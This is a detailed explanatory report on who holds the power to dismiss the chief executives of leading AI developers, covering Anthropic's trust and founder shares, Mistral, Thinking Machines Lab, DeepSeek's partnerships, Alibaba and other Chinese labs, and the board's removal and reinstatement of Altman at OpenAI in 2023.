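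Mowshowitz's summary gives no figure for the majority of employees that the founders would need. If a bare majority were enough, a chief executive's supporters could probably gather it soon after an unpopular dismissal. A requirement of 85% would let a small minority of employees protect the trust, but even that might not be enough if Anthropic's staff rallied to Amodei as strongly as OpenAI's did to Altman in 2023.

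If the old 85% threshold applied to the general vote now, the founders would start with 50.1% from Class F and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Class A holders could not reach the threshold without the founders, because they hold only 49.9% of the vote.

In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law School that investors would have the final say on the company's mission. The new structure largely addresses that objection because, as long as Class F exists, investors cannot overrule the trust through the general vote unless the founders join them or cannot agree. The founders now have the best chance of overruling the trustees, and one of them is the chief executive the trustees are meant to check.

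The form of the override matters as well as its size. The founders and employees could quickly reverse a dismissal that the trust's directors had just voted for only if they have a standing right to overrule the trustees, which they could use without the board. If the override requires a charter amendment, the board must normally propose the amendment first, and a majority elected by the trust could refuse.

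If they do have that right and use it to end the trust's power to elect directors, the general vote would fill all seven seats, and Founder LLC would decide who got them. Four founders could then elect directors who would reinstate Amodei. Unlike Zuckerberg, who could reverse his own dismissal with only his own signature, Amodei would need support from at least three other founders and however many employees the rules require.

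Employees voting on this decision would know the company better than outside shareholders do and may notice a reckless chief executive earlier. But management hires them, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and many own shares whose value might fall if Amodei left. Their votes would be a better safeguard against founders who wanted to abolish the trust for money than against a popular chief executive who wanted his job back.

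### Why Anthropic built it this way

The founders wanted directors who would answer to somebody other than investors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected to face decisions with consequences far beyond the company. Trustees with no financial stake were supposed to give directors a reason to take those consequences seriously.

The case for Class F rests on the founders' own qualities. The filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* notes that the filing also lists a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture among Anthropic's advantages. Founders at many companies make similar claims, and shareholders cannot easily test them.

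A better argument for Class F is that it separates control from wealth, so the founders can give away billions of dollars in shares without losing their votes. Those votes also cannot pass to a buyer who accumulates Class A shares, which matters to a company that worries about hostile or authoritarian groups gaining control of its technology. But the founders will have less money at risk as they donate their shares, so a fall in the share price will do less to discipline them. That is tolerable if the trust is a real check on the founders, but rather worrying if they can overrule it.

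Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T share would disappear or be acquired by somebody with no commitment to the mission. In the second case, according to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The filing describes the purpose of such plans as preserving "long-term flexibility". But the public benefit provisions limit what directors may do rather than who can dismiss them, so they would not replace the trust as a check on the chief executive.

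### Would the trustees use their power?

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. As with the OpenAI Foundation, nobody can buy control of the trust, but no outside voters can correct it either. The short terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has become too close to management, but they also let a majority drop one who has become too critical.

The trustees' backgrounds are also a concern. The registration statement describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might act confidently if Amodei misled the board or broke the law. They would have more trouble judging whether he was about to release a dangerous model,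 and would probably depend on Anthropic's staff for much of the evidence.

Doubts about the directors' and trustees' technical knowledge are reasonable but easy to overstate. Both groups can hire experts, and deciding whether to trust a chief executive also takes general judgement. Bernanke, for one, is used to making unpopular decisions with large consequences. The more basic problem is that the trustees have no public record of opposing Amodei over anything important, so there is little evidence of how they would act in a dispute with him.

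Daniela Amodei's position is a different problem, because she chairs the board that is supposed to supervise her brother, the chief executive, while working for him as president. She also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and KSL reports that Anthropic used the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put her on that committee.

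Oddly, a member of the chief executive's family can join the nominating committee because the trust controls the board. Her roles do not give her a veto over his dismissal, since she has one vote and the trust elects its own directors. But a chair can often influence when a board meets and what it discusses, and a nominating committee can influence which candidates are considered. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the natural person to organise the outside directors if she would not.

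The most serious objection has been secrecy, because it prevented outsiders from testing the other objections. On 7 October loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could in principle oblige the trust to appoint particular people. If the trust had promised seats to candidates favoured by management, it would be much less independent than its share of board seats suggests.

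The listing made some of this public. The registration statement disclosed the powers of all five share classes, the rule for deadlocks in Founder LLC and the conditions under which Class F lapses. Anthropic also filed 33 exhibits, which disclosed Amazon's ownership cap and Amodei's right to vote the two charities' shares. The most important terms for a trustee considering dismissing Amodei are the number of trustees who must agree, any promises about whom the trust appoints, and the number of employees who could help the founders reverse the decision.

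## Who can remove the chief executive at Mistral and other private startups?

Outsiders can seldom be sure who can remove the chief executive of a private AI startup, because the terms are often in unpublished contracts between founders and investors. Mistral, the leading European developer, says its founders have majority control. If so, its investors probably cannot remove Arthur Mensch without help from at least one of his two co-founders. At Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, Mira Murati reportedly has more votes on the board than all the other directors combined, so they could not dismiss her.

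### How founders and investors divide control

A private company has few shareholders, and the large ones usually negotiate their rights before they invest. Some of those rights go into the charter, which both Delaware and France require companies to file with a public registry. Others go into a shareholders' agreement, which is a private contract.

The agreement often settles who sits on the board. Each party promises to vote for the others' candidates and not to remove them. An investor with 10% of the shares can therefore keep a seat even if the founder has 60% of the votes, which would otherwise be enough to remove the investor's director.

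Garfinkle (2025) explains in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* that investors tend to gain board seats as a company raises money and can end up outnumbering the founders and independent directors. Suppose a startup begins with two founders on its board and adds one investor in each of three funding rounds. After the third round, the investors have three votes to the founders' two and can dismiss the chief executive. The founders may still own most of the shares, but if they have signed an agreement like the one above, they can't vote the investors off the board.

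Investors also ask for vetoes, commonly over issuing new shares, selling the company or changing the charter. A veto cannot remove a chief executive by itself, but when a startup is running out of money and needs to issue shares, an investor who can veto them can demand a new chief executive in return for approval. Pressure from investors can force out even a founder with plenty of votes, as it did at Uber and WeWork.

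A veto over hiring and firing managers, like the one MPower's lenders obtained, is more direct. An investor can use it to protect a chief executive they like or to stop a dismissed founder from taking the job back.

### Mistral's articles set the rule for dismissing Mensch

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mistral's *Legal notice* lists it as a simplified joint-stock company, or SAS, on the Paris register. French law requires an SAS to have a president but not a board. It leaves most other management questions to the company's articles, including who can dismiss the president and whether they need a reason.

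Dismissal by a board, as in Delaware, is therefore only one of several arrangements that Mistral could have chosen.

| If the articles give the decision to | Who could remove Mensch |
|---|---|
| Shareholders, by simple majority | Anyone who can gather more than half of the votes |
| Shareholders, by a larger majority | The same people with more support, so a smaller group could protect him |
| A board or committee | A majority of its members, or whoever can replace them |
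| Shareholders, unanimously | Nobody without his consent, if he can vote his own shares |

The dismissal clause in the articles would show which of these applies. A shareholders' agreement could add to that clause, for instance if investors had promised to support Mensch as long as the founders kept a certain stake.

Mensch's exact legal post also matters, because the articles of an SAS can set a different dismissal rule for each post. He appears as *directeur général* in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the record of a hearing in the lower house of the French parliament. The term is the usual French translation of "chief executive", but in an SAS it can also mean a separate officer who serves alongside the president.

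### Do Mistral's founders still have a majority?

Mistral and Mensch have described the founders' control in several ways, which do not all mean the same thing:

- In 2024 Mensch said that Mistral remained entirely under its founders' control, according to Cafetech's *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech*.
- In September 2025 the company said that the founders together kept majority control, as Columbia Gorge News reported.
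- At about the same time, Mensch said that the three founders and the employees would remain majority shareholders, according to Oninvest.
- In May 2026 he told the Assemblée nationale under oath that venture capital firms held less than 30% of the company.

The second statement is about the founders alone, while in the third they reach a majority only with the employees' shares. This matters because the founders' own stakes are fairly small. Each held at least 8% in September 2025, or at least 24% together, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). That is well short of half.

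The founders could still have a majority if their shares carry extra votes. With 24% of the equity, they would have about 39% of the votes at two votes per share and 56% at four. They might also own considerably more than Bloomberg's minimum, or "control" might mean a contractual right to choose most of the board.

In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, so the new shares make up at most a seventh of the company. The round diluted every shareholder who did not buy enough new shares to keep their percentage. A founders' stake of 24% would have fallen to a little under 21%. With four votes per share, the founders would still have a narrow majority of 51% of the votes.

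The claim about founders and employees is more likely to be out of date. If they held barely half of the shares in September 2025, the new round would have cut that to about 43%, unless employees have received more shares since. They would have needed more than 58% before the round to keep a majority.

Even if the founders together have a majority of the votes, Mensch alone may not. Suppose the three founders share 51% equally, so that each has 17%, and a simple majority of shareholders can dismiss the chief executive. Investors and employees, with the other 49%, could not remove Mensch alone. If Lample voted with them, about two-thirds of the investor and employee votes would be enough to remove him. If Lacroix did too, about a third would be enough.

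On these assumptions, Mensch's co-founders are the people most able to remove him. He does not control them the way Zuckerberg controls Meta's directors, so they could be an effective check. But they have worked with him since the company began, and would probably vote with investors against him only after a serious falling-out.

### What ASML's investment gave it

ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, became Mistral's largest outside shareholder in September 2025. Two days before the announcement, unnamed sources told Reuters that ASML was likely to get a board seat (*ASML Becomes Mistral AI’s Top Shareholder After Leading Latest Funding Round*, 2025). Oninvest later reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, would join Mistral's board of directors.

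In its own, more modest account, ASML (2025) announced that it was investing €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and that Dassen would sit on the Strategic Committee, where ASML would have "an advisory role" on strategy and technology. The 11% is "fully diluted", which means it also counts shares that people could acquire later, for instance by exercising options.

The ASML announcement is the best evidence for what Dassen's seat involves, and it indicates an advisory role, which would not let him dismiss Mensch. The committee's name does not establish its powers, because an SAS can give a strategic committee the powers of a board. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) describes Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, an adviser to Mistral since its founding, as a board member as of January 2025. It is unclear whether the board and the committee are the same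 body.

ASML may also have vetoes that it did not announce, as large investors often do. But it has roughly a tenth of the equity and one seat, so it would need support from many others to force Mensch out.

The French state is another shareholder with limited influence over the removal of Mistral's chief executive. It holds an indirect stake, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), and the public investment bank Bpifrance has invested in several rounds. At the parliamentary hearing, Mensch mentioned a Bpifrance board seat, but he seems to have meant the board of Campus IA, a data centre project in which Mistral has a small stake. An investment gives the government a say over Mistral's chief executive only if the shares or a contract include that right.

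A takeover would be another way to replace Mensch. He told the hearing that Mistral turns down would-be buyers because it wants to stay independent and eventually list its shares. A buyer could try to buy shares from investors without his agreement, but the articles of an SAS can require the company's approval for every sale. If Mistral's do, a hostile buyer could not quietly build a large stake.

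### Can Thinking Machines Lab's board outvote Murati?

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab. In spring 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was negotiating to lead a $2 billion investment in the company. Garfinkle describes a report by the technology news site The Information that the deal would give Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment, and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond.

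If there are *n* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes, exactly the number needed for a majority.

| Other directors | Their votes combined | Murati's votes | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Adding directors would not let the others outvote Murati, because she gains a vote with each one. The others also could not hold a valid meeting without her if Thinking Machines is a Delaware corporation, as most American startups of this kind are. When a Delaware charter gives directors unequal votes, the quorum depends on votes rather than the number of people, and the other directors have less than half of the votes.

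Under these terms the board could dismiss Murati only if she abstained or a rule stopped her from voting on her own job. OpenAI has such a rule, but the reports about Thinking Machines don't mention one. Unlike Zuckerberg, who would have to reverse his dismissal afterward, Murati could vote hers down at the meeting.

Murati's weighted board vote doesn't protect her from shareholders, who could vote her off the board. The Information also reported that the founding team's shares carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones. The team therefore needs only about 1% of the equity for a majority of the votes, compared with 9.1% if its shares carried ten times as many. But the report attributes those shares to the team as a whole, so Murati's own position depends on how many she has and whether her colleagues have agreed to vote with her.

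This evidence is second-hand and concerns a deal that was still under negotiation. It should be possible to check whether the weighted vote was adopted, because a Delaware charter would have to state it, and anyone can order a copy from the state, as Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's. The charter would also show how many votes the founding team's shares carry.

### Why investors would accept such terms

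Nnamdi Okike, a venture capitalist at 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that few investors would. He thought the weighted vote defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors would have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. This seems right about formal power, since the other directors could advise Murati or resign in public but could not overrule her.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures gave a reason to invest anyway. If the startup failed, a large company such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team, and the investors would get their money back. If it succeeded, they would own part of the next Google. Justin Stevens, another investor, thought that such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder would have without them.

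Butler's argument depends on the team staying together, but it began to break up in January 2026, when three founding members left for OpenAI, where they had worked before, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026). Murati told staff at a meeting that she had fired one of them, her co-founder and chief technology officer Barret Zoph, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. The other two, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which relies on The Information.

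The dismissal did not test Murati's weighted vote, because a chief executive can ordinarily dismiss a chief technology officer without asking the board. Although she could outvote her directors, she could not make researchers stay, and The Decoder wrote that the departures might endanger a planned funding round at a $50 billion valuation.

New investors could use a round like that to ask for an ordinary board. Garfinkle notes that founders have to keep earning such unusual rights, since investors bring back more traditional terms if a company performs poorly. Murati could refuse, but would then have to find the money elsewhere. That gives investors some influence over her position, though a startup with several years of cash could ignore them until it ran low.

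### Safe Superintelligence

Even less is public about Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He became chief executive in July 2025, when his co-founder Daniel Gross left. As an OpenAI director, Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman.

The company set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling other products first. It therefore depends on investors for money, but they have no regular sales figures to judge its founder by. Whether they could replace him depends on the board seats and votes they negotiated, which are not public. He was famous and raised billions of dollars before having a product, so he was probably in a strong position to keep control, but this is a guess based on his bargaining power.

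### What a funding round or listing brings into the open

Funding announcements usually give the amount, the valuation and the main investors. Mistral's September 2026 announcement named more than 20 investors, led by Samsung Electronics, but did not state any investor's votes or board seats. The whole round came to no more than about 14% of the company, so Samsung bought less than that. ASML disclosed more in 2025, including its percentage stake and its committee seat.

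Companies disclose much more about who controls them when they list their shares. SpaceX's removal clause and Anthropic's special founder share both became widely known through the companies' registration statements. A company that lists in the European Union must publish a prospectus naming its major shareholders, explaining any differences in their voting rights and stating who controls it.

According to eNCA, Mensch said in November 2026 that Mistral would not list that year but was "definitely getting ready for it", and that Europe was the natural place to list. A prospectus would probably disclose most of what is still unknown about the founders' votes.

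It might not show the rule that protects Mensch today, though, because an SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated stock market. Mistral would first have to change its legal form or list through another company. The usual legal form for a listing is a *société anonyme*, whose rules are much less flexible. Its board can normally dismiss the chief executive at any time, and its shareholders can dismiss the directors at any time.

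The founders could still keep a majority of the votes by holding shares with extra voting rights, which French law has allowed newly listed companies to create since 2024. Those rights last at most ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. A French listing could therefore give Mistral's founders firm control at first but force them to win over other shareholders later. Musk's and Zuckerberg's supervoting shares have no such time limit.

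## Who can remove the chief executive at DeepSeek and other Chinese developers?

No other shareholder can remove Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, as long as he controls the partnership that owns about half the company. Company records strongly suggest he does. Other Chinese developers spread the power to remove a chief executive more widely. Alibaba's chief executive depends on a partnership of senior managers, and Zhipu's needs the support of shareholders, who have one vote per share. At any of these companies, the Chinese state can also force a leader out without owning a majority of the shares.

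### How Chinese law removes a director or manager

The nearest equivalent to a chief executive in China's company law is the "manager", whom the board appoints and can dismiss. Shareholders elect the directors, much as in Delaware. Under Article 71 of the law in force since July 2024, they can also remove a director without cause and with immediate effect, as Mondaq's *Analysis of the struggle for control of Chinese companies* explains. A director removed early without good reason can claim compensation but cannot get the seat back.

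DeepSeek is a limited liability company, so its shareholders vote in proportion to the capital they have subscribed, unless the articles provide otherwise. Ordinary decisions need more than half of all votes, and changes to the articles need two-thirds. A small company can have a single director instead of a board.

Every Chinese company also has a legal representative, an individual who acts in its name and can bind it. The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires this person to be a director or manager. Shareholders can restrict the representative's powers, but the restrictions do not affect outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. Anyone taking over a company therefore needs to change the registered representative quickly.

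Registering a new legal representative used to be difficult because some registration offices wanted the outgoing representative's signature, which many refused to give. The new representative now signs instead. Shareholders still have 60 days to ask a court to cancel a dismissal if the resolution broke the rules on calling or voting at a meeting.

DeepSeek's legal representative is Pei Tian, not Liang, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, a November 2026 report of registry data. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a company profile by an American data firm, shows that Pei was also executive director and general manager in January 2025 and lists Liang only as founder. If Liang still holds neither post, a rival would gain little by winning a vote to dismiss the general manager, because Liang could keep running DeepSeek through his votes as a shareholder.

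### Who owns DeepSeek?

DeepSeek has five registered shareholders. The stakes below date from a change on 17 November 2026 and come from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | Stake | Who directs its votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership of Liang and colleagues | 49.70% | Its managing partner, Ningbo Chengpu |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership for second-round investors | 17.27% | Its managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce |
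| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership for first-round investors | 7.04% | Hangzhou Chengce |
| A state fund for the AI industry | 0.39% | The fund |

In a Chinese limited partnership, the managing partner runs the business and votes its shares, while the limited partners mainly supply money. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) reported that Hangzhou Chengce manages both investor partnerships and that Liang owns 99% of Chengce. Liang directs 17% of DeepSeek's votes through the second-round partnership, although Chengce's contribution to it is only about 5,000 yuan (roughly $750) out of 3.4 billion yuan of registered capital.

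Liang's direct and indirect stake comes to about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). This measures his economic interest, so it understates his votes.

An older figure of 84.3% is still cited. Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* gave it in April 2026, just after Liang had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%. The figure was probably already out of date, because Exovera's records imply 84.3% before the increase and about 89.5% after it.

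No company belonging to High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang also founded, is among DeepSeek's five registered shareholders, although Fortune (2026) described High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner in July. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's early work, and some of Liang's partners in Cheng'en have held senior posts at the fund. Liang is also High-Flyer's controlling shareholder, so even if the fund had a say at DeepSeek, it would not be an independent check on him.

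### What outside investors received in 2026

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, when it raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds. The first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages rather than into DeepSeek, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026).

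The second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest contributors. State-owned investors reportedly supplied 27% of the money.

Investors in the two partnerships have no votes at DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The state AI fund does have votes because it holds its shares directly. According to the commentary *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (虎嗅网, 2026), first-round investors also got no board seats and agreed not to sell for five years, but DeepSeek has not confirmed these terms.

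*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) cites a source who said that some second-round investors asked for better terms and were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Liang could insist on his terms because demand for the shares exceeded supply. DeepSeek will probably not need more cash for some time.

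### Could anyone outvote Liang?

Liang's own shares and those held by the two investor partnerships carry 49.91% of the votes, assuming votes follow registered capital. That is just short of half, so his control depends on Cheng'en.

| Who directs Cheng'en | Votes Liang directs | All other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang | 99.61% | 0.39% |
| Somebody opposed to him | 49.91% | 50.09% |

If somebody else directed Cheng'en, that person and the state fund could together outvote Liang, though neither could alone. The fund would then have the deciding vote on who ran the company, with a stake of only 0.39%.

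This is very unlikely, because Liang appears to control Cheng'en's managing partner, Ningbo Chengpu. Exovera's profile attributes a 68.21% interest in Chengpu to the High-Flyer group. But that column probably shows Liang's holdings, because its 84.29% figure for DeepSeek matches his personal stake at the time.

The November 2026 figure supports this reading. In January 2025 Liang held 50.1% of Cheng'en directly, and Chengpu and another partnership held the other 49.9%. If he also owned 68.21% of that remainder, his total interest in Cheng'en was

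50.1% + (49.9% × 68.21%) = 84.1%

Cheng'en now has 49.70% of DeepSeek, so Liang holds 41.8% of DeepSeek through it. Adding his direct 25.6% gives 67.4%, the figure reported in November. Whoever calculated that figure evidently assumed that Cheng'en's ownership had not changed. A 68% interest in Chengpu would be enough to choose its management and, by a narrow margin, to rewrite its articles.

The investors would gain little by replacing Chengce as managing partner of their partnerships, even if the partnership agreements let them. They and the state fund would together have 24.7% of DeepSeek's votes, and Liang and Cheng'en would have the other 75.3%.

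A stock market listing could make more of this public. DeepSeek has hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 郑. 刘 reported market talk of a prospectus by the end of 2026 and a listing in 2027. STAR Market rules require that a company's controller has not changed in the two years before the company applies. Investors who want to sell their shares after a listing therefore have a good reason to leave Liang in place.

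### Alibaba's partners nominate most of the board

Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, has a large, dispersed group of shareholders, but they do not freely choose most of its directors. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers and founders, has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board. The partnership had 17 members as of Alibaba's June 2025 annual report, including Eddie Wu, who became chief executive in September 2023.

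The partners choose their candidates by majority vote, and shareholders then vote on them at the annual meeting. If shareholders reject a candidate, they cannot fill the seat themselves, and the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing the partnership's nomination right requires 95% of the votes cast, so holders of slightly more than 5% of those votes can block a change.

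Alibaba's board can dismiss Wu, but whether a dismissal lasted would depend mainly on his fellow partners. Nine of the 17 could nominate directors who would either keep him out or bring him back. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, which could delay either outcome.

The partnership could be an effective check on Wu, because he has only one vote in it. But most partners work for Alibaba and lose their partnership if they leave. As chief executive, Wu can influence who stays, so these partners may hesitate to oppose him. Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, and Joe Tsai, its chairman, are exempt from the employment rule and would find it easier to oppose him. Wu can himself replace the head of the Qwen team, who is a lab head.

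### Founder votes at Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their prospectuses disclosed who controlled them. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is still private.

| Developer | Votes | How the chief executive could lose the job | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | One vote per share; a group of founders had about a third before the listing | The board dismisses him; a majority of votes at a shareholders' meeting can change the board | December 2025 |
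| MiniMax | Founder shares with extra votes | The board dismisses him, but he can probably reverse it | December 2025 |
| Moonshot | Not public; Alibaba had about 36% of the equity | Depends on unpublished articles and contracts | May 2024 |

Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive. The founders' group includes the chief scientist, Tang Jie, and the chairman, Liu Debing, who have agreed to vote together. The listing diluted the group to roughly 30%. Article 71 also applies to Zhipu, a Chinese joint stock company.

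The group's 30% would be a majority only if holders of less than 60% of the shares took part in a meeting. Outside investors could therefore overrule Zhipu's founders, but only if turnout was high and they broadly agreed.

MiniMax's founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, is in a stronger position because he holds supervoting shares. Hong Kong allows these shares to carry at most ten votes each and normally requires their holders to own at least 10% of the company together at listing. Holders with exactly 10% would have about 53% of the votes at ten votes per share.

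Hong Kong also limits those extra votes more than Delaware or Texas does, by giving each share only one vote on appointing or removing an independent director. If MiniMax's board dismissed Yan, he could not use his extra votes to remove the independent directors who had voted against him, whereas Zuckerberg could at Meta. Yan could still replace the other directors, and perhaps elect enough new ones to outnumber the independents.

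The extra votes also end if their holder dies, becomes incapacitated or leaves the board, so Yan's heirs could not keep them. Musk's heirs could keep his ten votes per share at SpaceX.

Much less is known about Yang Zhilin's position at Moonshot. Alibaba disclosed in May 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for a 36% stake in the company, which later funding rounds have probably diluted. Alibaba could not remove Yang with a stake of that size without other votes, although it may also have vetoes or board seats. Registry records for the Chinese operating company may not show who can dismiss him, because Chinese startups with foreign investors often have an offshore parent that controls the Chinese company by contract. In that case, the parent's articles and shareholder agreements determine who can dismiss the chief executive.

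### How the Chinese state can force a leader out

Chinese officials can end a founder's control without a majority of the votes. Article 18 of China's company law provides for Communist Party organisations inside companies and requires companies to support their activities. These organisations get no shares under the article and no power to dismiss a private company's manager, but the party can use them to make its wishes known.

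The state also buys small stakes that come with special rights, often called "golden shares". In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and one of the subsidiary's three board seats. That director cannot dismiss anyone alone, though the other two may be reluctant to defy the state's representative. The state fund owns 0.39% of DeepSeek, with no publicly known special right to veto decisions or appoint a director. 虎嗅网 describes the fund's vote as connected with computing power but doesn't explain what that covers.

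Regulators have the most direct influence because they can withhold something the company needs. The best-documented case is that of Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled the payments company Ant Group. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Officials summoned him for a meeting on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the world's largest at the time. In April 2021 regulators ordered Ant to restructure its business.

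Jack Ma gave up control of Ant Group in January 2023. He had directed 53.46% of Ant's votes through a company that managed two partnerships, a structure much like the one Liang uses at DeepSeek. After the change he had 6.2% of the votes, and Ant announced that no shareholder, alone or with others, controlled it any longer.

The sequence strongly suggests that official pressure contributed to Ma's decision, but no public order required him to surrender his votes. Ant presented the change as an improvement in its governance. Newspapers reported in 2022, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had approved the plan without demanding it and that Ma had been considering it for years. Those reports may be true even if Ma was responding to pressure, because a founder whose company cannot list or restructure without official approval has good reason to offer concessions before anybody demands them.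 The change of controller also made Ant wait longer before it could apply to list again, a delay that a purely commercial decision would probably have avoided.

DeepSeek's planned listing needs regulatory approval, which could give officials similar influence over Liang. They have shown no public sign of wanting him removed. Liang spoke at a meeting hosted by Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, and state-owned companies invested heavily in DeepSeek in 2026 but did not get control.

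## What has happened when boards or investors tried to remove a founder?

Jack Ma gave up control of Ant Group without losing a vote. Founders elsewhere have kept or lost their jobs for reasons not found in company charters. OpenAI's directors lawfully dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, although he had no votes as a shareholder. Travis Kalanick at Uber and Adam Neumann at WeWork resigned despite their strong voting rights. Each outcome depended heavily on people who could withhold something the company needed, usually labour or money.

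### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

Three directors left OpenAI's nonprofit board during 2023, which cut it from nine members to six, so four votes were now enough to remove Altman. Three of the remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

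Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He waited because he thought it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

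The four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman, as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. They didn't need permission from anyone outside the board, as Confino (2023) described at the time in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. That included Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman he was being removed, and it published a statement immediately. In the statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, the board had told her only the night before, and she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Brockman lost his board seat,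 and he and the head of research resigned from the company that evening.

### How Altman got his job back

Microsoft spent Saturday preparing to take in Altman and his staff. Its lawyers set up a new subsidiary, with papers ready to file on Monday morning. The company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's 770 employees would cost roughly $25 billion, or more than $30 million each, mostly to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

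Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and others from OpenAI.

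By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter's demands that the board appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign in full. Otherwise, the signatories said, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

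Fortune (2023) reported its journalist's understanding that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. Those investors stood to lose their whole investment if the staff left for Microsoft, because they could not move their money there.

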